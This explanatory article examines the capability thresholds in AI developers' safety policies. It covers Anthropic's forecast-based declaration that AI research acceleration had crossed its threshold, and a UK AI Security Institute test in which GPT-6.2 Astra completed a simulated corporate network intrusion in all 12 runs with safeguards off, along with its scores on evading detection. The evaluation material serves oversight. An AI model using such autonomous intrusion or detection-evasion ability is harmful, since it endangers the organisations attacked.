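Most developers use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found such thresholds in nine of 12 published safety policies, according to a count cited by Anterola and colleagues. OpenAI's "High" threshold for cyberattacks, for example, covers a model that can automate complete operations against "reasonably hardened targets". Its "Critical" threshold includes models that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given a single high-level goal.

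These thresholds are easier to apply than a limit on expected harm, because testers can observe what a model does and don't have to estimate how many criminals will use it. But they vary from company to company. In April 2026, OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as High and added safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the simulated network in six of ten runs, compared with two of ten for GPT-5.5, though the difference could easily be chance. Anthropic had not set a cyber threshold. An earlier version of its policy had put off the decision, and the February 2026 version dropped the category.

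### A threshold met in advance

Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. It applies if the company observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate they would without significant help from AI, and if automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase. On 10 November 2026, in a filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic announced that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as basing this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had published its assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold.

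The tests in drug trials and aviation use data that investigators have already collected. Anthropic allows a forecast to count toward its threshold because test scores show faster progress only after the research behind them is finished. In an earlier version of the filing, the company admitted that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only after it happened.

Even past progress is hard to measure. In August, Anthropic reported an acceleration of less than a factor of two. METR, which saw the full report, calculated 1.97 from the company's own figures and thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. The result was so close to the threshold that a small change in method could change the conclusion.

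A wrong forecast does little harm if it was used to justify more caution. But the same wording also lets a company forecast that it will stay below a threshold, which outsiders would struggle to challenge. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Zinner adds that the filing names no future models and gives no size or date for the expected acceleration.

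Anterola and colleagues propose a rule that outsiders could check with public test scores. OpenAI's own threshold is roughly five times the normal rate of progress for several months. If that means three months, it yields the same extra progress as Anthropic's doubling for a year:

$$(5 - 1) \times 3 \text{ months} = (2 - 1) \times 12 \text{ months} = 12 \text{ months}$$

The faster, shorter version is proposed as a minimum that every company could accept, and it is easier to check than Anthropic's policy. Anthropic's models improved by 16 points on a combined index in the 134 days before Mythos Preview, while the same gain took 357 days in an earlier period. That is 2.66 times the earlier rate, well below the fivefold increase that would trigger the rule. But the rule misses the steady acceleration that Anthropic's policy is meant to catch. A company whose progress doubled and stayed doubled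 for ten years would never trigger it, although the company would meet Anthropic's threshold after the first year.

### From no successes to twelve out of twelve

Forecasts matter because a test of one model may give little warning of what the next can do. On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) described a new simulated company network called Zero Energy. Its builders had reviewed the design for security and had not deliberately added a way to break in. The institute tested three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards switched off.

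The oldest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs before an unrelated technical problem stopped the twelfth. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12, so its true success rate on this network is above 78% with 95% confidence.

The result doesn't mean that the model could break into any real company. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Still, the model's fastest run took only 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

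The first step, from Sol to GPT-6 Astra, looked much smaller on other tests. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a separate evaluation by the security company Irregular, Sol averaged 94% on simulated network attacks and GPT-6 Astra averaged 100%. On evading detection, Sol scored 51% and GPT-6 Astra 52%. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. OpenAI's earlier models had reached only High, but after preliminary tests of Astra, the company concluded that it could not rule out Critical.

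Sol was already close to the maximum on some of Irregular's tests, so its successor could score only slightly higher. On Zero Energy, Sol scored zero, which doesn't show how close it came. Counting partial progress can show improvement before a model succeeds. On the older 32-step network, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 11 steps and Opus 4.6 averaged 16, both without completing it. Mythos Preview then averaged 22 and completed it six times out of ten. The step counts were therefore rising while the completion rate was still zero. But GPT-5.5 also averaged 22 steps and completed the network only twice, so even a good measure of partial progress doesn't show exactly when a model will start to succeed.

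A developer could not have used Sol's result on Zero Energy to work out a safety margin wide enough to cover the next version, because the margin would have had to stretch from no successes to success in every completed run.
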